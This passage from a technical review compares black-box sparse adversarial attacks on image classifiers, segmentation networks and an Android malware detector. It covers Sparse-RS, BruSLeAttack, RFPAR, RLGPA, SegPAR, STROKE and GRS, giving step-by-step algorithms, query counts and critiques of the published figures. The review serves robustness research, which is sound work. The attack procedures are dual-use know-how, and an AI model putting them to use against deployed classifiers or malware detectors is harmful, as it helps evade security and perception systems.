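The second stage works on one square patch at a time, choosing places where the two pictures still differ a lot. Within a patch, the attacker again spares the edges, and fades the change out towards the border so that the patch doesn't create new edges. After 25 failures in a row, the attacker switches to CGBA-H, a version of CGBA for targeted attacks. The switch happened after 550 to 600 queries on average, depending on the network.

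Swaminathan and Akgün tested TEA on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and four networks. TEA took 251 queries on average to reduce the distance between the pictures in a pair by 60%. The next best attack, AHA, which adapts its search to earlier successes and failures, took 845. The claim of 70% fewer queries comes from this comparison.

The table gives the median Euclidean distance on ResNet-50. The right column is the lowest median among the four rival attacks at each budget, because the published figures for the first few hundred queries seem to have some columns swapped. (CGBA's median supposedly rises from 64 to 84 between 500 and 602 queries.)

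| Queries | TEA, followed by CGBA-H | Best of the other four attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| 500 | 46.8 | 64.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.1 | 52.1 |
| 2,500 | 29.7 | 33.2 |
| 5,000 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

TEA has a large lead at 500 queries, but the lead is gone by 5,000. The early distances are also very large. At a distance of 46.8, almost 12 times the limit of 4.0 that Ilyas and colleagues call typical, the picture still differs plainly from the one it should resemble. TEA and CGBA-H together needed 20,000 queries to reach 4.0, and by then the edges no longer made much difference.

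On the vision transformer, the early lead may be much smaller. One table in the paper gives a median of 44.5 for AHA and 43.4 for TEA after 554 queries. Another table gives 49.5 for AHA after 1,000 queries, but the figure shouldn't rise with more queries if an attack keeps its best picture.

Computing the edge map takes no queries and no second network, so the attacker uses queries only to check that the label hasn't changed. If the target model doesn't rely on those edges, the label changes early and the first stage ends, so a poor map wastes only a few queries. It is less clear how much of TEA's saving in queries comes from the edges, because the rival attacks differ from it in the whole search procedure. Moving in large steps and then patch by patch might save many queries without any edge map. Running TEA with $M$ set to zero everywhere would separate the effect of the edge map from that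 of the search procedure.

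## Can an attack learn which pixels matter while it runs?

An attacker with a surrogate, an object detector or an edge filter has an importance map before the search begins. The search's own queries also give information about which pixels matter, since accepted and rejected changes indicate which pixels help and which don't. An attacker who records both can choose the next change better without extra queries.

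### Two early forms

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017) uses a greedy local search. The attacker changes pixels one at a time, with one query each, and keeps the few changes that most lower the correct class's score. The next round tests only pixels near the ones just kept. This can take many queries, for example up to 605 per round when searching an 11 by 11 window around each of five pixels.

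The ZOO attack from 2017 learns which regions matter instead of which single pixels. The attacker divides the picture into regions, measures how much the attack has changed each one so far, and draws the coordinates for each small batch more often from regions with large changes. This assumes that the optimiser makes large changes where the loss responds strongly. The method takes no extra queries, but it can keep neglecting a region whose pixels matter more, because a region that the attack has rarely sampled shows only small changes.

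Both methods rely on influential pixels lying close together. If they were scattered at random, a useful pixel would say nothing about its neighbours.

### Sparse-RS, a search without a map

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, built a search that keeps no record of pixels at all, which makes it the natural baseline for attacks that do. Andriushchenko and Croce had also worked on Square Attack, and Sparse-RS applies the same idea, random search, to a pixel budget $k$:

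1. Pick $k$ pixels at random. Give each a random colour in which every channel is either 0 or 1, which allows eight colours. Query the result.
2. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels at random and give each one of the eight colours.
3. Query the new picture. Keep the swap if the loss improves, and otherwise undo it.
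4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the queries run down.

In an untargeted attack, the loss is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. In a targeted attack, it is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. With $k=50$ and a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack swaps 7 or 8 pixels at a time for the first 50 queries, 4 until query 200, 3 until query 500, and 1 from query 4,000 onwards.

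Swapping many pixels at once works well only at the start of an attack. Suppose 5% of the unchanged pixels would help. Adding eight at random brings in at least one helpful pixel 34% of the time, compared with 5% for adding one. But the attack also removes eight of its 50 changed pixels. Early on, if two of the 50 are helpful, it keeps both 70% of the time. Later, if 25 are helpful, it keeps them all only 0.2% of the time.

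The table gives results on ImageNet images that the classifiers labeled correctly before the attack. The budget was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Goal and pixel budget | VGG-16: success, mean and median queries | ResNet-50: success, mean and median queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any wrong label, 50 pixels | 97.6%, 737, 88 | 94.6%, 1,176, 150 |
| Any wrong label, 150 pixels | 100%, 171, 25 | 100%, 359, 49 |
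| Chosen label, 150 pixels | 98.2%, 9,895, 4,914 | 95.6%, 14,470, 6,960 |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of the picture. Attacks that used estimated gradients did much worse with the same budgets.

With 150 pixels on VGG-16, half of the attacks finish within 25 queries, and an attacker can't learn much about 50,176 pixels from 25 answers. The mean query counts are much higher because of a minority of difficult pictures. They apparently count each failure as the full budget, so on ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, the 5.4% of attacks that fail account for 540 of the mean of 1,176 queries. A record of useful pixels could help on these difficult pictures and in targeted attacks.

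Blind swaps also beat some attacks that use much more information about the classifier. Croce and colleagues compared the classifiers' error rates after different attacks, this time including pictures that the classifiers got wrong even without an attack. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS brought the error rate to 98.2% on VGG-16 and 95.8% on ResNet-50. PGD$_0$, a white-box attack that follows the true gradient, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Croce and colleagues say this is because the problem is discrete, so an attack that moves in small continuous steps easily gets stuck when it may change only a fixed number of pixels. However, the white-box attack PDPGD did better than Sparse-RS in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 150 single colour values instead of pixels, succeeding on 94.2% of pictures compared with 80.0%.

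Unlike Sparse-RS, the earlier black-box attack CornerSearch measures the effect of every pixel before it starts combining them. It tries eight colours at each pixel, which takes 401,408 queries for one ImageNet picture, then ranks the results and uses the ranking to sample combinations of pixels. With about 600,000 queries and 50 pixels, it brought the error rate to 82.0% on VGG-16 and 72.0% on ResNet-50. Because it needs so many queries, Croce and colleagues ran it on only 100 pictures, and it was originally designed to change as few pixels as possible, but it still did worse than Sparse-RS with 60 times as many queries.

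### How long blind swaps take

A simple additive model shows what an attacker loses by keeping no record. Suppose a picture has $N$ pixels, of which $g$ are helpful. Changing a helpful pixel improves the loss, and changing any other pixel has no effect on it. The attacker changes $k$ pixels at a time, swaps one of them for another at each step, and succeeds once $r$ of the $k$ are helpful.

If $j$ of the changed pixels are already helpful, a swap makes progress only if it drops an unhelpful pixel, which has probability $(k-j)/k$, and adds a helpful one, which has probability $(g-j)/(N-k)$. The attacker rejects any swap that drops a helpful pixel for an unhelpful one, so $j$ never falls. The expected wait for each step forward is one divided by the product of the two probabilities. Starting from $j_0$ helpful pixels, the total is

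$$\mathbb E[T]=\sum_{j=j_0}^{r-1}\frac{k\,(N-k)}{(k-j)(g-j)} .$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has $N=1{,}024$ pixels. With $k=20$, $g=50$, $r=10$ and $j_0=0$, the sum is about 300 steps. The first helpful pixel takes 20 steps on average and the tenth takes 45. A random start usually contains about one helpful pixel, which saves about 20 steps. If only one of the eight colours works at each helpful pixel, the expected number of steps rises eightfold, to about 2,400.

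Croce and colleagues proved the case where an attack on a linear classifier with binary inputs starts with no helpful pixels and must end with all $k$ helpful. They conclude that the number of queries can grow more slowly than the number of inputs, as long as the attacker accepts any $k$ inputs from a large enough group of helpful ones.

The formula shows how large that group has to be. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who changes 50 pixels changes 150 of them. The search takes fewer steps than measuring every value once only if the attacker accepts any 150 of the best 960 or so, and even then it takes about 150,000 steps. The real attack took a median of 150 queries on ResNet-50, a thousand times fewer. Real classifiers therefore seem to fail long before the attacker gets close to the best set of pixels. The theorem also doesn't cover the larger swaps at the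 start.

### What a record can save

In the additive model, if a swap improves the loss, the added pixel must help, so the attacker can avoid ever dropping it again. They then always drop an unhelpful pixel, so if a swap fails, the added pixel doesn't help and they needn't try it again. With both rules, the search amounts to drawing pixels without repeats, which takes $r(N-k+1)/(g+1)$ steps on average. The table gives expected steps for the CIFAR-10 example.

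| Method | 10 of the 20 changed pixels must help | All 20 must help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind swaps | 300 | 2,071 |
| Never drop a pixel that has helped | 222 | 506 |
| Also never retry a pixel that has failed | 197 | 394 |
| Measure every pixel first | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The record saves about a third of the queries when the pixel budget is large. It saves four fifths when the budget is small, because many blind swaps would then remove pixels that the attack needs. In both cases, measuring every pixel first takes more queries than learning during the search.

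Recording the result for each pixel saves no more tries than drawing pixels without repeats. To save more, the attacker has to learn something about pixels they haven't tried. In the example, finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 tries. If half of its neighbours were also helpful, finding a second among them would take only about two more.

### BruSLeAttack's record

*BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) learns which pixels matter during a score-based search. According to the summary in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026), the attack replaces pixels with pixels from a synthetic picture, with a fixed limit on how many it can change, and uses a Bayesian search to choose which ones. A Bayesian search estimates each pixel's chance of being useful and revises the estimates after each answer from the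 model under attack.

Using one synthetic picture gives every pixel a single possible replacement colour, so a tally for each pixel measures the effect of one specific change. In Sparse-RS, a pixel gets a new random colour each time it returns, so one tally per pixel would mix the effects of eight different colours. But with fixed colours, the attack can't make good use of a pixel if the synthetic picture gives it the wrong colour.

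Learning is harder when several pixels change at once, because the attacker doesn't know which of them caused the improvement. Suppose each unchanged pixel has a 5% chance of being helpful, and the attacker adds eight while dropping only unhelpful ones. If the loss improves, the chance for each of the eight rises only to 15%. If it doesn't improve, then in the additive model all eight are unhelpful. A failure with a large group is more informative about each pixel than a success. In a real classifier, pixel effects interact, so a failed swap may still contain a useful pixel.

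The best available comparison with Sparse-RS is indirect. BruSLeAttack reached 98.0% success with 913 queries in the GreedyPixel tests, while Sparse-RS reached 94.6% with 1,176 queries in its own paper. Both used 50 pixels on a ResNet-50. The difference is consistent with a modest gain from the record. But the test pictures differed, and the GreedyPixel tests allowed 20,000 queries per picture instead of 10,000, which could explain the higher success rate.

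### Remembering and forgetting

Song, Ko and Jung (2024), in *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their attack, RFPAR, trains a small network to propose pixels. The network takes in the picture and produces a probability distribution over positions and colours. The attacker draws pixels from this distribution, queries the changed picture and computes a reward from the answer. A standard learning rule, REINFORCE, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by

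$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the network gave to the chosen pixels $a$, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a step size. Choices with higher rewards become more likely.

The attacker keeps the best set of pixels found so far. When the reward stops improving, they apply that set to the picture, reset the network's weights and start again from the changed picture. Resetting the weights makes sense if the benefit of changing a pixel depends on which others have already changed, as the weak correlations in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* suggest. However, the attacker must then use queries to train a new network in every round.

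Unlike a tally, a network can learn about pixels the attack hasn't tried. RFPAR draws positions from a Gaussian distribution, so a reward at one position also raises the probability of nearby positions. The original attack uses scores and was designed for classifiers and object detectors, but the comparisons below involve a version that uses only labels.

### When the attacker sees only a label

Sparse decision-based attacks start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, with nearly every pixel changed, and restore as many original pixels as they can while keeping it mislabeled. Each query shows only whether the image is still mislabeled after the attack restores one group of pixels.

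The best number of pixels to restore at once depends on how many unnecessary changes remain. Suppose 100 pixels have changed and the wrong label depends on 10 of them. Restoring nine random pixels at once keeps the wrong label 37% of the time, so the attack restores 3.3 pixels per query on average. Restoring them one at a time averages only 0.9 per query. Once 20 changed pixels are left, restoring one at a time averages 0.5 per query, and restoring pairs averages slightly less. An efficient attack should therefore start with large groups and end with small ones.

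Pointwise, an early attack of this type, greedily tests which pixels it can restore. SparseEvo, introduced in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022), uses an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of masks, which are lists of ones and zeros marking the pixels that stay changed. It combines masks, randomly restores some more pixels and queries the model with the result. If the model still gives the wrong label, the new mask can replace a worse one. Pixels that the wrong label depends on tend to stay in all the surviving masks, so the population holds what the attack has learned.

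*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that chooses how to restore pixels, but not which ones. At each decision, the network picks one of seven combinations of group size and ordering rule, and the attacker uses it to test up to 32 groups. Each group contains 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4% of the colour values that are still changed, so the groups shrink as the attack progresses. One rule puts the smallest changes first, another orders random groups by the average size of their changes, and the third uses a memory of earlier tests. The network receives 56 numbers about the attack's progress, such as the remaining queries and how well each combination has worked lately, and keeps its weights from one picture to the next.

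The memory rule scores each value by

$$m_i=\frac{n_i^{+}+1}{n_i^{+}+n_i^{-}+2},$$

where $n_i^+$ and $n_i^-$ count the successful and failed tests that included value $i$. This looks like a Bayesian estimate of how safely the attacker can restore the value. But after a successful test the value goes back to its original state and is no longer a candidate. Every remaining candidate therefore has $n_i^+=0$, and the score is $1/(n_i^-+2)$. In practice, the rule tests groups whose members have failed least often so far. It is close to the rule in the additive model that says never to retry a failed pixel.

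Zhou and colleagues tested 100 CIFAR-10 and 200 ImageNet pictures for each type of attack. The table shows the median share of colour values still changed, so lower is better.

| Target, goal, queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label, 1,000 | 42.2% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label, 2,000 | 22.4% | 1.8% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, any wrong label, 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
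| ImageNet ResNet-50, chosen label, 10,000 | 74.6% | 2.75% | 1.16% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, chosen label, 20,000 | 65.6% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

In the last row, RLGPA still changes about 510 colour values, which means at least 170 pixels. Sparse-RS, which uses the model's scores, took a median of 6,960 queries to get a chosen label by changing 150 pixels on its ResNet-50. The settings differ, but on these figures an attack without scores needs roughly three times as many queries.

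RLGPA does much worse than SparseEvo on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the network improving from picture to picture, but that doesn't explain why the number of queries for each picture matters. The group sizes offer a simpler explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. With groups of 0.2%, an attacker would still have about 7% of the values left after 1,000 queries even if every test succeeded, and RLGPA's median was 8.7%. The largest groups could go faster, but the memory rule can't be used with groups that large.

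To measure how much the network contributes, Zhou and colleagues froze it at different stages and tested it on 20 other CIFAR-10 pictures. Before it had learned from any attacks, it left a median of 165 values changed. After attacks on 40 pictures, it left 23. The network evidently learned something, but 40 attacks at 2,000 queries each take 80,000 queries.

But the simplest rule, the memory rule with a fixed group size, did about as well as RLGPA. In a separate test on 100 pictures with identical starting points, RLGPA left a median of 24.5 values changed and the memory rule left 25.5, a difference far from statistically significant ($p=0.85$). Choosing among the seven combinations at random was significantly worse than RLGPA. The network may therefore have learned mainly that the memory rule is best, which an attacker could have known in advance.

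Group size made no measurable difference either. On CIFAR-10, all three group sizes shrink to single values once 250 values are left, so they differ only earlier in the attack. The groups did need to be redrawn after each decision. When they stayed fixed, the median rose from 24.5 to 128.

### One label per pixel

Learning helps more clearly in attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, person or sky. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) attacks such networks using only the labels. Each query returns a label for every pixel, and the share of pixels whose label has changed works much like a score, so a label-only attacker gets much more information than it would from a classifier.

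Song and colleagues built SegPAR from RFPAR, which works on the whole picture. They found that RFPAR's proposals concentrate on a few regions where the model is easy to fool. SegPAR uses the labels from the first query to divide the picture into regions by class. Its network then proposes pixels for each class separately and receives a separate reward for each.

SegPAR also changes the reward. The label-only version of RFPAR counts the pixels whose label has changed since the previous step. SegPAR instead compares each label with the original prediction, counting new errors as $+1$, lost errors as $-1$ and switches between wrong labels as 0. Suppose a step gives 50 correctly labelled pixels a wrong label, returns 30 to their original labels and switches 20 from one wrong label to another. RFPAR counts 100 changes, while SegPAR's reward is proportional to 20, the net increase in wrongly labelled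 pixels.

The tests used 100 pictures from each of three datasets, with at most about 1,000 queries per picture and a target of 5% of the pixels. The table shows the mean intersection over union, a standard measure of how well the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over classes. A lower score means a stronger attack. Song and colleagues also adapted Sparse-RS to this task and ran it with both rewards.

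| Network, dataset | Before the attack | Sparse-RS, old reward | Sparse-RS, new reward | RFPAR, old reward | SegPAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 0.798 | 0.172 | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.101 |
| DeepLabV3, ADE20K | 0.377 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| DeepLabV3, VOC2012 | 0.861 | 0.423 | 0.258 | 0.466 | 0.238 |
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 0.793 | 0.153 | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.057 |
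| PSPNet, ADE20K | 0.380 | 0.121 | 0.092 | 0.143 | 0.087 |
| PSPNet, VOC2012 | 0.860 | 0.536 | 0.304 | 0.529 | 0.240 |

With the old reward, RFPAR's learned proposals did no better than Sparse-RS's random swaps in five of the six rows, though RFPAR changed somewhat fewer pixels. The new reward improved Sparse-RS's results in every row, and on VOC2012 it closed most of the gap between Sparse-RS and SegPAR. SegPAR still did better in every row, and it changed 2.2% to 3.5% of the pixels, compared with 4.8% to 4.9% for Sparse-RS. Its lead was largest on Cityscapes, whose high-resolution street scenes give a search the most pixels to choose from.

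Some of this lead may come from dividing the image by class, which requires no learning. Comparing SegPAR with an attack that chooses pixels at random within each class region would show how much the network's proposals add.

Transformers were harder to attack. On Cityscapes, SegPAR reduced the measure from 0.802 to 0.341 for SegFormer and from 0.780 to 0.481 for SETR, while RFPAR reduced it to 0.566 and 0.527. SegPAR also beat RFPAR on all the adversarially trained networks that Song and colleagues tested, though on Cityscapes its lead was smaller than on ordinary convolutional networks. On one adversarially trained PSPNet, for example, SegPAR reached 0.384 and RFPAR reached 0.450.

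### Strokes instead of a map

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, take the opposite approach and keep no record at all. Their score-based attack paints thin rectangles at random positions and angles. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, each is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack has two phases:

1. Try 25 random strokes and keep the best. Repeat until the strokes cover a set share of the picture, nominally 1% or 2%.
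2. Remove one of the strokes, try 25 random replacements, and keep the best if it improves on the old one. Then do the same with the next stroke.

The second phase blindly swaps larger pieces. Gupta and colleagues found that this phase helps most when the attack covers a small area. On ResNet-50 with a budget of 10,000 queries, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

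They compared STROKE with Patch-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for a single square patch. Patch-RS repaints random squares inside the patch and moves the whole patch at every fifth step. They also included IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches in several parts. In a rerun on the same pictures and hardware, with a nominal 2% of the area and up to 10,000 queries, the results on ResNet-50 were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
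| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.5 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE used half as many queries as Patch-RS but only 5% fewer than IMPACT, so its main advantage over IMPACT is speed. Gupta and colleagues compare with published figures for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where IMPACT succeeded more often than STROKE at a nominal 2% (57.8% against 43.0%).

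The area limit makes STROKE look better than it is. The first phase ends when the average coverage over a batch of pictures, including those already fooled, reaches the threshold. If the attack fools 90% of the pictures at 1% coverage, the strokes on the harder 10% can grow to cover 11% before the average reaches a 2% threshold, unless a limit on the number of strokes stops the attack first. Patch-RS, by contrast, has to keep to its limit on every picture.

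Gupta and colleagues didn't include the version of Sparse-RS that changes scattered single pixels. In the Sparse-RS paper, that version fooled a ResNet-50 on every picture by changing 150 pixels, or 0.3% of the area, and needed 359 queries on average. STROKE at a nominal 2% used about twice as many queries, though the pictures and possibly the network's weights were different. Strokes look more like scratches or pen marks than scattered pixels do, but there is no sign in these figures that strokes save queries.

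## Does choosing pixels by importance beat choosing them at random?

Sparse-RS picks the pixels it swaps at random, and attacks that learn as they run have mostly beaten it by modest margins. A more direct test compares an attack that ranks pixels with one that picks them at random, giving both the same pixel budget and number of queries. Croce and colleagues ran such a test when they introduced Sparse-RS. They built two attacks for comparison that estimate the loss gradient from queries and change the pixels where the estimate is largest.

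### Ranking pixels by an estimated gradient

One rival, JSMA-CE, adapts the saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues. It ranks pixels by the gradient of a single number, the cross-entropy loss, instead of using the derivatives of all 1,000 class scores. The black-box version works like this:

1. Draw five random Gaussian directions. Query the clean picture shifted forwards and backwards along each one, which takes ten queries.
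2. Add the results to a running estimate of the gradient, as in NES.
3. Add up the magnitudes of the estimate over the three colour channels of each pixel. Repaint the $k$ pixels with the largest sums, setting each channel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the estimate.
4. Query the repainted picture. If the label hasn't changed, go back to the first step and refine the estimate.

With 10,000 queries the attacker gets 1,000 guesses at the best set of pixels. (The queries in step 4 don't count towards the budget, so the attack really makes about 11,000.)

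The other competing method is PGD$_0$, which moves the whole picture along the gradient and then undoes the change everywhere except at $k$ pixels. Its black-box version estimates the gradient from one random direction, using two queries per step. Croce and colleagues found that using more directions per step gave similar success rates but took more queries. For targeted attacks, they used 50 directions and carried the estimate over from step to step.

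The table gives success rates and average numbers of queries on ImageNet. In the averages, each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Target, goal, pixel budget | JSMA-CE, estimated gradient | PGD$_0$, estimated gradient | Sparse-RS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, any wrong label, 50 | 33.5%, 7,157 | 49.1%, 5,563 | 97.6%, 737 |
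| ResNet-50, any wrong label, 50 | 29.0%, 7,509 | 38.0%, 6,458 | 94.6%, 1,176 |
| VGG-16, any wrong label, 150 | 58.8%, 4,692 | 68.1%, 3,447 | 100%, 171 |
| ResNet-50, any wrong label, 150 | 49.4%, 5,617 | 59.4%, 4,263 | 100%, 359 |
| VGG-16, chosen label, 150 | 0.0%, 100,000 | 0.4%, 99,890 | 98.2%, 9,895 |
| ResNet-50, chosen label, 150 | 0.0%, 100,000 | 1.4%, 99,357 | 95.6%, 14,470 |

Blind swaps win by a wide margin in every row. One reason is that the gradient estimates are too noisy to rank pixels. With its full budget, JSMA-CE measures 5,000 random directions. Each entry of the estimate then has a random error of about 1.4% of the gradient's length, and the largest of the 150,528 errors is about 6.5%. A typical gradient entry is only 0.26% of that length, so an entry has to be about 25 times larger than usual to stand out from the noise.

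A better gradient estimate wouldn't necessarily have helped JSMA-CE, though. When Croce and colleagues ran it with the true gradient and 50 pixels, VGG-16 misclassified 42.6% of the pictures, compared with 49.6% for the estimated gradient. (These rates include pictures that the network gets wrong without an attack.) On ResNet-50 the rates were 39.6% and 44.8%. The attack builds only one set of pixels when it has the true gradient, but tries up to 1,000 different sets when it uses the estimate. The extra tries apparently helped more than the accurate ranking. The true gradient did help PGD$_0$, raising the error rate on VGG-16 from 61.4% to 87.0%, but Sparse-RS reached 98.2%.

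These results don't isolate the effect of the ranking, because the attacks also differ in how they handle changes that don't improve the loss. Sparse-RS keeps a swap only if the loss improves. PGD$_0$ takes every step, whether or not it helps, and JSMA-CE uses the modified image only to check whether the attack has succeeded.

Croce and colleagues' experiments with square patches suggest that the gradient is more useful for choosing colours than for choosing pixels. A patch attack has to find one good location and then a colour for every pixel inside it. On VGG-16, with a 20 by 20 patch, a white-box attack succeeded on 98.3% of pictures, the same attack with an estimated gradient on 55.1%, and their random search on 87.8%. On ResNet-50, the figures were 82.2%, 40.6% and 79.5%. The true gradient beat random search when the pixels were next to each other, at least on VGG-16, but did worse when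 the pixels could be anywhere.

### The same test on Android apps

In malware detection, each feature is either present or absent, so the attacker only has to choose which features to change, whereas an attacker who changes a pixel must also choose its new colour. Croce and colleagues attacked a small network trained on Drebin, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app is a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features. To keep the app working, the attacker may only add features, and only in the app's manifest, the file that declares what the app contains and needs. This leaves 233,727 candidates, of which the attacker may add 80 or 160.

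Both rival attacks estimated the gradient at the original app and refined the estimate with more queries. JSMA-CE then switched on the $k$ absent features with the largest positive entries in that estimate. Sparse-RS beat both rivals at both budgets, with a large lead early in the attack. Croce and colleagues, who publish only curves for this test, suggest that the early estimates are too imprecise to find the most relevant features.

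The competing methods also had an advantage that a real attacker wouldn't have. According to the pseudocode, they estimate the gradient by adding Gaussian noise to the feature list, which produces values such as 0.7 or −1.3. No real app has such feature values, so an attacker who could only submit apps couldn't make these queries. Sparse-RS submits only valid feature lists.

### Ranking pixels with the true gradient

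*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* separates how an attack proposes a change from how it decides whether to keep it, which Croce and colleagues' comparison mixes. The paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does but uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try. GRS is a white-box method that runs a backward pass through the network at every step, so a black-box attacker can't use it. The paper's experiments are still relevant to black-box attacks because they show how much a ranking of pixels helps when the gradient behind it is exact.

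The trouble with such a ranking is that the gradient describes tiny changes, while a repaint is a large one. Let $m$ be the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, which the attacker wants to reduce. Suppose that a repaint moves pixel $i$ by the vector $v$, and that $g_i$ is the gradient of $m$ at that pixel. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, then after a fraction $t$ of the move it has changed by at most $\lambda t\|v\|$. Adding up the resulting errors along the way gives the bound from the first section:

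$$\bigl|\Delta m-\langle g_i,v\rangle\bigr|\;\le\;\int_0^1\lambda\,t\,\|v\|^2\,dt\;=\;\frac{\lambda\|v\|^2}{2}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda C}{2},$$

where $\Delta m$ is the true change in the gap and $C$ is the number of colour channels. The last step holds because each channel changes by at most 1.

The gradient therefore guarantees an improvement from a repaint only if the predicted gain is larger than $\lambda C/2$. It guarantees the order of two pixels only if their predicted gains differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. A little curvature can spoil a ranking. On a ResNet-18 trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, repainting the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted gains should have reduced the gap by 0.074 on average, but it increased the gap by 0.020. The bound allows an error of that size once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.06.

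Networks with sharp bends in their response satisfy the assumption only piecewise. The paper measured the reliability of the rankings directly rather than estimating $\lambda$. For each network, it ran a trial search with a pixel budget and stopped it before step 1,000. It then tried every possible single addition and every possible single removal on 64 pictures for which the search hadn't yet fooled the network, and compared the results with the gradient's predictions.

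The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the predicted and true effects put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Networks | Pixels to add | Pixels to drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
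| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |

The ordinary correlations for additions, given in the first section, are similarly weak. On ImageNet, the gradient is almost no help in choosing which pixel to add, but it helps considerably in choosing which of the changed pixels to restore. On CIFAR-10, the ranking for drops was clearly better on five of the nine robust networks, and the ranking for additions was as good or better on the other four.

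The measurements come from pictures on which the attack had not yet succeeded after almost 1,000 steps, so they cover the difficult cases. The gradient may be a better guide at the start of an attack.

### Following the ranking loosely

GRS favors highly ranked pixels but can still choose others. It rescales the predicted gains to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then proposes each pixel with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the rescaled score and $T$ is the temperature. A pixel four standard deviations above average gets 55 times the weight of an average pixel at $T=1$, and 2.7 times the weight at $T=4$. At very high temperatures, the choice is nearly uniform.

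A high temperature limits the damage from a useless ranking. If the scores followed a bell curve and were no higher on average for helpful pixels than for the rest, proposals would succeed at most 3% less often than random ones at $T=4$, but up to 39% less often at $T=1$. On ImageNet the scores are much more uneven than a bell curve, and on the robust convolutional networks an attacker with $T=2$ effectively chooses among only one to three of the 50,126 available pixels.

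GRS therefore uses $T=4$ for pixels to add and $T=1$ for pixels to drop, where the ranking is often more reliable and there are only $k$ candidates. It sets the colour of each new pixel by the sign of the gradient. It keeps a swap only if the loss improves, and it doesn't propose a pixel again until another swap has succeeded.

The next table shows what each choice contributes on two robust ResNet-50s, with a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 steps. The numbers are robust accuracy, the share of all test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

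| How the attacker picks pixels | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse-RS | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Random additions and drops, colours from the gradient's sign | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Random additions, drops by the ranking | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| The same, without repeated proposals | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| GRS, which also follows the ranking loosely for additions | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| GRS with additions at $T=1$ | 13.0% | 11.0% |

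This is the cleanest available comparison of importance with chance, since the rest of the search stays the same. Picking by importance beats picking at random if the attacker follows the ranking loosely. Together, the rankings and the rule against repeats reduced the share of pictures that survived the attack by 2.4 percentage points on one network and 1.6 on the other, which is 24% and 17% of the pictures that survived random picks. Following the ranking for additions closely worked worse than Sparse-RS, which uses no gradient.

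The differences are small in absolute terms. Each percentage point is 5 of 500 pictures, and GRS's settings were chosen using these same pictures. But the changes that distinguish GRS from an earlier version helped by similar amounts on separate test pictures.

On CIFAR-10, GRS was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points less effective with random proposals instead of ranked ones, and 0.9 to 2.5 points less effective with random colours instead of colours from the gradient. The acceptance rule had a much larger effect. When GRS kept every proposed swap, 9.1 to 29.2 more pictures in every hundred survived the attack.

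### Against sparse-AutoAttack

Researchers usually test a network's robustness to pixel attacks by running several attacks and counting the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) introduce one such ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two runs of their white-box attack, sPGD, with one run of Sparse-RS. Each run takes up to 10,000 steps.

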